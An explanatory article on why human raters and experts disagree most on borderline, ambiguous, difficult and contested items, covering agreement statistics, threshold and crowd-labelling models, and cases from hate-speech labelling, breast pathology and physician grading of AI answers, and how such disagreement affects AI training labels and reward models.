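# Why annotators and experts disagree most on hard cases, and what that does to AI training

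## What counts as a hard case and how disagreement is measured

AI models learn much of their behaviour from human judgement. People mark posts as abusive or harmless, grade answers and choose the better of two replies, and developers train and test models on the results. These people, called raters, may be paid crowd workers or specialists such as doctors and lawyers. Each thing they judge, such as a post, an exam question with its answer, or a model's reply, is called an item. Raters agree on easy items far more often than on hard ones, yet most training methods keep a single verdict per item, no matter how much the raters disagreed.

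*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 verdicts on each of several thousand short texts. For many of these, raters read a context and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Two items show how much agreement can vary. One context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Ninety-three raters chose "neither" and seven chose "definitely correct". Another describes someone gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty raters chose "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither". Carelessness explains little of this split, since every rater had passed a test on easy items and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on hidden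 easy items fell below 75%.

A single label loses almost no information about the headphones, but for the parachute it presents a roughly even split as a fact. If such splits are concentrated on the items that call for the most judgement, training labels are least reliable on those items, and the question is how that affects the models.

### How human verdicts reach a model

Direct labelling is the oldest route. Several raters label each item, a majority vote or adjudication reduces their labels to one, and a model learns to reproduce that label. In adjudication, a further rater, a panel or a discussion decides the label. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual expert version, in which two or three specialists annotate each item and an adjudication step fixes one "gold" label. A soft label instead keeps the share of raters who chose each label,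 so the parachute enters training as half and half.

Chatbots learn largely from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one, which makes a preference pair. MultiPref, one of two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Diverging Preferences*, holds about 10,000 such pairs with four raters on each. The verdicts train a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score. Under the common Bradley–Terry method, the scores r_A and r_B of two replies fix the probability that a rater prefers A:

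P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one reply leads by two points, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices. A second round of training then makes the chatbot favour replies that score well, so disagreement among raters affects the chatbot only through the scores.

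Raters can also score a reply on its own against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria or a described scale. The simplest rubric is a single scale. In HelpSteer2, the other dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, three to five raters scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a reward model can learn to predict that score directly.

When a question has a checkable answer, an answer key replaces the rater. Someone writes the reference answer once, and a program marks the model's answers against it, either to score a test or to set the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Because the same key is used for every marking, any mistake its writer makes is repeated each time. People can also disagree about what the key should say. A validator who checked *TruthfulQA* (2021), a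 test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, described a disagreement or ambiguity on 6% of instances, half of them about the question and half about particular reference answers. A very small gap between two models' scores may therefore reflect the marking rather than their truthfulness.

### Four kinds of hard case

Items split raters for different reasons, and the reason decides whether there is a right answer to find.

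A borderline item lies close to the line between two labels. For example, veterinary eye specialists grade the drainage angle of a dog's eye as unaffected, mildly affected, moderately affected or severely affected. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) converts these grades into breeding advice, and only a severe grade leads to advice against breeding. Two examiners may see almost the same thing in an eye between moderate and severe and still give opposite advice. There is a right answer to the extent that the scheme fixes the line, but a slight difference in perception is enough to miss it. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) describes the same pattern in ratings of quality, where people tend to agree about very good and very bad things and vary more over middling ones.

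An ambiguous item allows more than one reading. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked raters which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. Every rater chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Raters disagreed about a sentence saying that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce. A reader may infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, or may hold that the sentence does not state this. The item has no single right answer until someone specifies which reading to apply.

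Annotators often disagree because the instructions are incomplete. The question "Is there a dog in this image?" is ambiguous when the image shows a wolf or a toy dog, and Pradhan and colleagues point out that a shopping site and a maker of self-driving cars would want different answers. Expertise does not make up for incomplete instructions. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, had two human-rights lawyers highlight the facts that bore on each alleged violation in 40 court cases. The lawyers agreed only weakly, mainly because the task left out legal context. For example, it named Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights without saying which of its several parts was at issue.

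In one experiment, raters disagreed more when they were given more context. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked raters whether one text followed from another, showing them single words, then sentences, then a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Some of the increase is because longer texts are more tiring to judge, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

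A difficult item has a right answer that few people can find or check. Uma and colleagues reproduce photographs of a cat, an airplane and a deer, each 32 pixels square, on which fewer than 30% of rater pairs agreed. Although the images are blurry, each has one correct label. Many expert exam questions are also difficult in this sense. A good enough expert can resolve a difficult item but not an ambiguous one.

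A contested item divides informed raters because their standards or values differ. One prompt in MultiPref is a request for ideas for a video game in which the player overthrows the US government; one reply is a refusal and the other helps. Two raters can understand both replies and still prefer different ones. Uma and colleagues say that any single label would be "purely arbitrary" for comparable items, such as tweets that may or may not be sexist. That slightly overstates the problem, since a company can adopt a policy and label by it consistently, though the policy would not be evidence that the dissenting raters had misjudged anything.

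Real items may fit more than one of these descriptions, and sorting them takes judgement. Raters also make mistakes on easy items, so some disagreement is noise under any theory of disagreement. In annotation projects that Uma and colleagues review, an estimated 15% to 30% of disagreements are due to plain error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that raters answer inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

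A case's difficulty is separate from its stakes. In a recorded planning dialogue that Uma and colleagues quote, a speaker asks for an engine to be hooked to a boxcar and then says to "send it to Corning". Raters cannot tell whether "it" is the engine or the boxcar, but the two travel together, so the answer makes no difference. Whether a person with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance is an easy question with a life at stake. A doubtful biopsy is both hard and high-stakes. Unless someone adds weights, agreement statistics count a disputed pronoun the same as a disputed tumour.

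### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, which can be either the share of items that received at least two different labels or the share of rater pairs whose labels differ. The headphones and the parachute look the same when counted by item, since each drew two labels, but a 93–7 split leaves 13% of rater pairs in disagreement, while a 50–50 split leaves just over half. Adding raters also tends to raise the share of items with disagreement, because any new rater may be the only one to disagree. Uma and colleagues report that in one set of 800 sentence pairs with ten raters each, 92% of the items had more than one label, yet the majority vote matched the expert label on 90%.

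Neither form allows for luck. Cohen's kappa does so for two raters. It takes the observed agreement p_o and the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce, and asks how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kowalska and colleagues give the verdicts of two examiners on the left eyes of 60 dogs:

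| | Examiner 2: breed | Examiner 2: do not breed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: breed | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: do not breed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 53 eyes out of 60, or 88%. If each had kept the same totals of approvals and rejections but assigned them at random, both would have approved (58/60) × (53/60) of the eyes, about 85.4%, and both would have rejected (2/60) × (7/60), about 0.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 85.8%, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18.

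Kappa is low because nearly every eye passes, so chance alone would produce 86% agreement, and the examiners' agreement was less than three percentage points higher. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the counts so that approvals and rejections were about equal, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, therefore warn against comparing kappas between studies. The original kappa is also imprecise because the sample was only 60 eyes; its 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.38.

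Still, the 0.18 reflects real disagreement about which eyes to reject. Between them, the two examiners rejected eight eyes, but they agreed on only one of those rejections. Their 88% agreement comes almost entirely from eyes that both passed. A training set with few hard cases can likewise look reliable because annotators agree on the easy ones.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two raters label ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four, so D_o is 0.4. Their twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two of these labels drawn at random would differ 44% of the time, so D_e is about 0.44. Alpha is therefore only 0.095, even though the raters agreed on six of the ten items. Alpha can also handle any number of raters and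 missing labels, and it can count small differences on a scale as less serious than large ones. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless Motion Capture* follows a common convention that treats values of 0.80 or higher as reliable and values below 0.67 as too weak for firm conclusions.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The consistency version ignores steady differences between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts them. If one rater gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the consistency value is 1 and the agreement value is 0.67. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) explains that a consistency value above the agreement value is a sign of systematic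 bias. Here the bias is a rater offset, one person's steady tendency to be stricter or more lenient than another. An offset does little harm when each rater compares two replies, since it cancels out, but it matters a good deal when a fixed pass mark turns scores into labels.

Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation describe a batch of items, so a low value does not show which items are hard. Finding those takes many raters per item. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers settled at around 15 to 20 raters per sentence, and five can mislead badly. Before Nie and colleagues collected their labels for the headphones item, three of its five raters had chosen "definitely correct". 100 new raters overturned the old majority on 25% of the image-caption items that Nie and colleagues chose because only three of five earlier raters had agreed.

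### Disagreement as noise, and the challenge to that view

For decades researchers treated a split among raters as a defect to remove. Much of the later work followed a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that each item has one true label that nobody observes directly. It estimates how often each rater errs and infers the most likely label from the votes. Under this assumption, researchers can learn only about the raters from a split. The assumption is reasonable for the blurred deer, which does have a true label.

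Aroyo and Welty listed seven "myths" of annotation, including that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that experts make better raters. Their medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences and tended to mark relations they knew to be true even where the sentence did not express them. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement is useful because it can indicate that a sentence is vague, that the labels overlap, or that a rater is doing poor work. The typhus sentences support this argument. Their broader claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" does not follow from such cases and fits difficult items poorly.

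Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the two views against each other. Raters used a sliding scale to judge how likely one sentence was to be true given another, and after filtering, the study had 496 sentence pairs with about 39 ratings each. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should scatter around a single value. For most pairs they did, but for 20% of pairs a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. Models that allowed for extra clusters generally predicted held-out ratings at least as well as a single-cluster model. The study deliberately gave raters little instruction, so a stricter definition of the task might have merged some of those clusters.

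Uma and colleagues brought this research together in 2021, comparing training methods on six datasets from language and vision. They included only tasks they regarded as objective and, as Xu and Jurgens point out, left subjectivity out of scope, so their results bear only indirectly on contested items. Xu and Jurgens, who surveyed more than 110 works, see a shift since then towards models that predict the whole spread of answers. But Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading conferences, conclude that the prevailing idea of "ground truth" still treats human disagreement as technical noise.

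## Why raters split most near a dividing line

Raters can disagree even when every item has a true label and everyone is careful. A person's perception of the same item varies a little from one judgement to the next, and this small variation changes the label only when the item is borderline. A short model makes this exact and shows how much adding raters can help.

### The threshold model

Welinder, Branson and colleagues tried such a model on a simple task in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*. Crowd workers looked at fuzzy ellipses tilted at various angles and picked out the ones that were more vertical than horizontal. An ellipse at exactly 45 degrees is neither, so nobody can classify it, and the task gets easier as the angle moves away from 45.

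In the model, each item has a position x on a scale, which here is how far the ellipse leans towards the vertical. Each rater has a cut-off c and answers "yes" to anything that seems to lie above it. The rater perceives the true position plus a random error, which changes with every judgement and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance of a "yes" is then

p = Φ((x − c) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

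Now take two raters with the same cut-off and the same size of error who judge independently. The first says yes and the second no with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p nears 0 or 1. With errors of size 1, the figures are:

| Distance of the item from the cut-off | Chance that a rater gives the likelier answer | Chance that two raters differ |
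|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

An item's distance from the dividing line is measured relative to the size of the rater's own errors. If experts' errors are half as large as other raters', an item at distance 1 for those raters is at distance 2 for the experts, and disagreement drops from 27% to 4%. Expertise therefore narrows the band around the line in which people disagree, but two experts still differ half the time on an item exactly on the line.

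The exact shape of the curve matters little. *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls* uses a slightly different S-shaped curve for baseball umpires, who decide whether a pitch was a "strike" or a "ball". The chance of a strike call falls as the pitch passes further from the centre of the strike zone. One number in the formula gives the distance at which the umpire is equally likely to make either call, and another gives how steeply the chance falls.

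Most items have more than one feature that a rater could go by. In another experiment, Welinder and colleagues showed workers pictures of two kinds of invented creatures. They told some workers that the kinds differed in height and others that the kinds differed in colour. Some creatures were easy for the workers who went by colour and hard for those who went by height, and others were the reverse. So an item can be near the line for one rater and far from it for another.

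### Why voting helps least where it is needed

The usual remedy for disagreement is a majority vote, but it helps little when each rater is barely better than chance. Suppose three independent raters are each right 90% of the time on an easier item. All three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%, so the majority is right 97% of the time. Voting cuts the error from 10% to 3%. On a harder item, where each rater is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives 57%, so voting cuts the error only from 45% to 43%.

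Adding raters helps slowly. The expected lead of the right answer grows in proportion to the number of votes n, while the random scatter in the count grows with the square root of n. If each rater is right with probability a, a majority that is right 95% of the time needs roughly

n ≈ 2.7 × a(1 − a) / (a − 0.5)²

raters. At 55% that is about 270 people for one item, and at 52.5% it is about 1,080. Five raters, a common number in annotation projects, reach only 59% when each is right 55% of the time.

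The idea that large groups find the truth goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 theorem concerns majority votes on yes-or-no questions such as guilt. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the theorem assumes voters are competent and independent. A competent voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which is barely true in cases close to the dividing line.

Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent is doubtful too. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, call it seemingly unrealistic that a large enough jury should be practically certain to be right. The assumption requires that only the facts of the case link the jurors' votes, but jurors in a courtroom all hear the same evidence. Raters also share their evidence. If the blur in a small photograph makes a deer look like a dog, it does so for every rater,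 and the majority will be wrong even with a thousand votes.

### When raters draw the line in different places

So far every rater has had the same cut-off, but in practice cut-offs differ, even among specialists. Doctors examine the retinas of premature babies for "plus disease", an abnormal change in the blood vessels that helps them decide who needs treatment. *SmartPlus*, which presents software for scoring these images, attributes the wide variation among specialists mainly to different cut-offs on a continuous scale. Two doctors may see the same vessels equally well and still give different diagnoses, because one has a lower cut-off for calling them abnormal.

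Such a difference is called a rater offset, and it also causes the most disagreement near the line. Suppose half the raters are lenient, with a cut-off of −1, and half are strict, with a cut-off of +1, again with errors of size 1. For an item at 0, a lenient rater says yes 84% of the time and a strict rater 16%, so the pool splits evenly. For an item at 4, almost everyone says yes.

Adding raters measures this kind of split more precisely but does not remove it, and which answer wins depends on how many strict and lenient people happen to be in the pool. The problem is worse when all the raters share the same offset. Suppose the written policy puts the line at 0 but all the raters apply a cut-off of 0.5. An item at 0.3 should get a "yes", but a single rater gives that answer 42% of the time, a majority of three 38% and a majority of 101 only about 5%. Pradhan and colleagues warn that voting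 can amplify a shared bias in this way.

Welinder and colleagues encountered the problem with photographs of waterbirds. They asked 40 workers per image whether it contained a duck. Some workers counted only ducks, some also counted grebes, and others counted both grebes and geese. The majority vote was right on only 68.3% of the 240 images, while answering "no duck" every time would have been right on 58%.

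When the intended line is known, it is fairly easy to correct for an annotator who is consistently stricter or more lenient than that line. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, does this with a model that places the potential harm of each claim and the severity of each annotator on one scale. The correction is harder to justify for contested items, because someone must first decide whose standard is right.

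Before correcting for a split, a developer needs to know whether it comes from random error or from lasting differences, and the votes alone can't settle that. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an even split between two replies is compatible with different situations. Every rater may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one reply and half the other, or all of them may have had no preference and had to guess because the form required a choice.

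Asking the same rater twice separates some of these sources of disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement equals the rate at which two different raters differ minus the rate at which one rater differs from their own earlier answer. In the example with cut-offs of −1 and +1, two random raters differ 50% of the time on the item at 0. A single rater who judges it twice gives different answers 27% of the time, so lasting disagreement is 23 percentage points. If everyone shared a cut-off of 0, both rates would be 50% and lasting disagreement would be zero.

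Repeating a question does not show whether a rater is wavering or being forced to guess, because guesses also change from one occasion to the next. Separating the two requires letting raters state no preference. The method also assumes that people judge afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer, random errors will look like firm opinions. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data built to match the theory.

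In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used real repeated judgements from the same annotators. Four annotators had labelled 500 sentence pairs for whether one sentence follows from the other, giving a reason each time. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose was whose. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, differences between items were the largest source of variation (a variance of 0.55, against 0.09 for annotators and 0.05 for the two rounds). When they counted only labels that the same annotator later rejected, the variance between items almost vanished and the variance between annotators rose to 1.41. Whether the items or the people seem to be the source of error depends a good deal on what counts as the correct label. Four annotators are very few for estimating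 how much people differ.

### How statistical models of raters treat difficulty

Dawid and Skene (1979) designed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records that might contain errors. The procedure starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each rater departs from those labels, then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to the raters who now seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

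Each rater gets a table of error rates, with one row for each true label. This handles offsets well, since a strict rater's table shows many missed "yes" labels and few false "yes" labels. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the weighting lets one rater who is right 90% of the time outweigh five who are right 60% of the time. *STABLEVAL* (2026) uses the same kind of table to combine human verdicts on AI systems.

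The weakness of Dawid and Skene's method is that it assumes a rater's error rates are the same for every item with a given true label. Suppose both labels were equally likely beforehand, and three raters who are each right 90% of the time overall all say yes. The method puts the chance that "yes" is correct at 99.9%. But if the item is so close to the line that each rater is right only 55% of the time, the true chance is 65%, so the method is overconfident on hard items.

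GLAD, a 2009 model from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adds a difficulty for each item. A rater with skill α labels an item correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where 1/β is the item's difficulty. The curve has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. A rater with a skill of 2.2 is right 90% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. As items get harder, accuracy slides towards a coin toss.

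Whitehill and colleagues simulated a mixture of good and bad raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Majority voting got 11.2% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. Every rater got every easy image right, so all of the voting errors were on hard images, where voting got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. The simulation favoured GLAD because the images varied in difficulty and GLAD takes difficulty into account. The gain was smaller on real photographs. When crowd workers judged whether 160 smiles were genuine, GLAD matched the experts' labels on 78% of them, compared with 72% for voting.

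*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) provides better evidence. Five dentists had each examined about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. Han and colleagues fitted 18 models to the verdicts, used each model to generate artificial verdicts, and checked whether these resembled the real ones. Dawid and Skene's model reproduced how many positive verdicts each dentist gave, but not how the verdicts were spread across the X-rays. Only three models passed by the researchers' standard, and all three included item difficulty. The simplest of the three, which added only a difficulty for each X-ray, passed most clearly. The dentists' disagreement was therefore concentrated on particular X-rays more than fixed error rates can explain.

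GLAD has the opposite gap, because it has no term for a rater's cut-off. It labelled 60.4% of the waterbird photographs correctly, which was worse than the plain majority vote. The model of Welinder and colleagues, which includes both difficulty and cut-offs, labelled 75.4% correctly. A developer who expects lasting differences between raters should therefore be wary of a model that includes only skill and difficulty.

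### Is the claim circular?

The dentists' disagreement was concentrated on some X-rays, but each X-ray's difficulty was estimated from their verdicts. If "hard" means "raters disagree about it", then raters disagree most about hard items by definition, and no data could show otherwise.

Published findings can easily be circular in this way. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), for instance, identifies boundary cases in a hate-speech dataset as posts whose votes were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", so every boundary case was bound to show disagreement. Chew and colleagues report that ambiguous sentence pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. But they derived ambiguity from the annotation patterns, as they acknowledge, and counted a label as wrong when it differed from the same annotators' consensus. Features measured from the text itself, such as sentence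 length and shared words, explained almost nothing.

The threshold model avoids circular reasoning only if someone can measure an item's position without looking at the votes. The ellipses meet this condition because their angles were fixed before anyone judged them. Welinder and colleagues gave their method only the votes, not the angles, and it still estimated that the ellipses near 45 degrees were the hardest. Baseball allows a similar check, because the distance of a pitch from the centre of the zone does not depend on the umpire's call. These are simple perceptual tasks, though, and nobody can measure how offensive a post is in the same way.

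For less tangible scales, one group of raters can identify the hard items and a second group can show how often people disagree on them. The second group matters because chance makes some easy items look contested. Even when 90% of people would give the same answer, five raters split three to two about 8% of the time. Uma and colleagues describe datasets with enough labels per item to divide raters this way. If the second group also splits, the disagreement comes from the item rather than chance, though the cause may be ambiguous wording or a clash of values instead of closeness to a line.

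The time annotators spend on a decision is another possible measure of its difficulty. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) covers 2,100 scoring decisions, each made by three trained annotators, who were unanimous on 90% of them. It also uses response times, adjusted for each person's usual speed. Split decisions tended to be slower, but some unanimous ones also took a long time. Response times are weaker evidence than an angle because they come from the same people making the same judgements.

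### Where the model fails

Raters can also split evenly when a sentence is ambiguous and its two readings fall far from the cut-off, on opposite sides. Raters who adopt different readings will disagree firmly, and each may give the same answer if asked again.

The more serious failure is agreement on a wrong answer. Under the model's assumption that errors scatter around the item's true position, near-unanimity means the item is far from the line and easy. But a shared misconception shifts the position everyone perceives. Suppose an item is truly at 0.5, just inside "yes", but a common mistake makes it appear to everyone to be at −2. Then 98% of raters say no, and two raters differ only 4% of the time, as they would on an easy item.

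Difficult items are the most likely to lead most raters to the same wrong answer, for example an exam question whose obvious answer is wrong for a reason that few specialists know. In GLAD, difficulty alone never pushes accuracy below 50%, so it can represent such a case only if the raters are modeled as consistently inverting their labels. In the simplest models that passed the test on the dentists' X-rays, accuracy can fall towards zero as difficulty rises. But a unanimous wrong "no" looks the same as a unanimous right one, so finding these errors requires evidence other than the votes, such as a biopsy, a proof or a specialist who knows why the obvious answer is wrong. Han and colleagues call the case in which most raters systematically give the wrong answer an open problem.

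## Where annotators and doctors disagree in practice

On most real tasks, researchers need many people to judge the same items to learn which ones cause the most disagreement. They have collected such judgments for abusive posts, breast biopsies and AI models' answers to medical questions, and the raters disagreed for quite different reasons.

### Hateful, offensive or normal

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers had definitions and examples, and only 253 of 621 candidates passed a trial round. Even so, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46, well below the usual minimum of 0.67.

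*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses the individual labels and counts a post as disputed if its three workers did not all agree. By that measure, 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts were disputed. The true figure is slightly higher because the standard version of the dataset leaves out 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels. If the rest of the dataset has the same rate of disagreement as the training posts, including those 919 raises the figure to about 51%.

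Of the 950 disputed posts in the test portion, 405 (42.6%) drew only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". Two of the three labels can be paired in three ways, so a third of the disputes would fall there if every pairing were equally likely. But the labels are not equally common. By majority vote, about 41% of posts are normal, 31% hateful and 28% offensive. If three workers picked labels at random in proportions p_a and p_b, the chance of a split between labels a and b would be

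3 × p_a × p_b × (p_a + p_b)

and about 24% of the two-label splits would be between "hate speech" and "offensive". The observed share is nearly twice that, so disputes do gather at this boundary.

Most disputes were about whether a post was abusive at all, rather than which kind of abuse it contained. In the other 545 disputed posts, at least one worker chose "normal". In 278 of these, two workers chose "normal" and one disagreed. In the remaining 267, one worker chose "normal" and the other two saw hate or offence.

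The clearest pattern is that workers split most often on posts whose majority label was "offensive". They split on 67.9% of those posts, 50.5% of the hateful ones and 35.5% of the normal ones. (The paper attaches a significance test to the 42.6%, but the test compares these three rates.) The rarity of the "offensive" label explains little of this, because workers who labelled at random in the proportions above would have split on 88%, 87% and 81%. A better explanation is that "offensive" is the middle category, so a post can be close to either "normal" or "hate speech". *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) reports the same ordering for tweets in Amharic, an Ethiopian language. All five annotators agreed on 49% of normal tweets, 38% of hateful ones and 31% of offensive ones.

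Some disagreements may come from workers misreading posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* checks this using the words that people in HateXplain marked as the reason for their label. In 58% of pairs where one person chose hateful and the other offensive, both people had marked at least half of the words that either marked. Pairs who chose the same label overlapped about as much. This is consistent with two people noticing the same insult and judging it differently. But two hasty readers would also both mark the most obvious slur. Some marks may also come from a different person than the label, because Mathew and colleagues could not always get the worker who had labelled a post to highlight it too.

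Some of the disagreement is probably plain error. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers with experience in the field reviewed 597 test posts where a model contradicted the recorded label. They judged 335 of them problematic. People who review only such conflicts are likely to find fault with labels, and some of the 335 concern the unclear line between offensive and hateful. Others were posts labeled "normal" that insulted people for their identity, which is harder to explain by different standards.

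The rate of disagreement also depends on which posts researchers choose. Mathew and colleagues used lists of abusive words to find posts, so even their normal posts often contain something that looks like abuse. *HateDay* (2024) covers random tweets from a single day, which are mostly harmless and easy to label. It used three annotators for each language or country, and all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. HateDay's annotators also practised until their alpha reached 0.7, and they had a firmer rule that only hateful tweets could have a target group. Workers on HateXplain recorded targets for offensive posts too, so they could not use the presence of a target to tell hateful posts from offensive ones.

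Even with careful instructions, annotators agree much less on some tasks than on others. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators label 1,500 items for each of seven tasks. Before the main round, the annotators tried out the guidelines and asked questions, and the researchers rewrote the unclear parts. Agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, then ranged from 0.39 for a two-way judgement about disease and privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 classes.

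### Breast biopsies

A pathologist diagnoses breast tissue by examining a slice of it under a microscope. The possible diagnoses range from benign, through atypia (abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), to invasive cancer. Tissue varies continuously along this range, and people have drawn the boundaries between diagnoses.

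*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested how consistently pathologists diagnose breast biopsies. In the study, 115 practising pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, using one slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. The reference was the joint diagnosis of three leading specialists, who had already diagnosed all 240 biopsies independently and then settled their differences in discussion.

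The pathologists matched the reference 75.3% of the time, but the rate varied a great deal by diagnosis:

| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Pathologists chose something more serious | Pathologists chose something less serious | Panel members' own first diagnoses agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
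| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

Of the 1,706 diagnoses that differed from the reference, 1,495 were off by one category. Nine pathologists called one atypia slide benign, thirteen called it atypia and five called it DCIS, so two of them picked at random would disagree about 65% of the time. By contrast, 28 of 29 pathologists agreed on one invasive cancer.

We would expect this if pathologists divided a continuous range at slightly different points. The result is not circular, because the panel set the categories and other people supplied the disagreement. But being in the middle doesn't fully explain the low agreement on atypia, since DCIS also has a category on each side and agreement on it was 84%. The line between benign and atypia seems especially hard to apply. Pathologists chose benign in 719 of the 2,070 readings of cases that the panel had called atypia.

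The pathologists often knew when their diagnoses were uncertain. They matched the reference on 81% of the slides they rated as easier and 62% of those rated as harder. Practice helped a little. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five.

Agreement would probably be higher than 75.3% in everyday work, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many hard cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. The 75.3% also measures agreement with a panel rather than accuracy. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence shows the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes any better than the participants' do.

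Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists saw the same biopsies again after six months. They repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and only 53% of atypia cases. Their rates of agreement with the panel were similar, at 96%, 84% and 48%. One cannot simply subtract one set of rates from the other, since matching a panel is different from matching a colleague. But the rates suggest that much of the disagreement over atypia comes from individual pathologists changing their judgements, rather than from two camps with settled standards.

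### Physicians who grade medical answers

HealthBench is a dataset for testing how well AI models answer health questions. In one part, physicians read a conversation and judged whether a model's reply met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. They counted each pairing of a reply with a criterion as one case, for a total of 29,511 cases across 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

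Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians answering at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). A kappa-style correction for chance gives a score of roughly 0.36. The physicians agreed more often than they would by chance, but much of their raw agreement is expected when most verdicts are "met".

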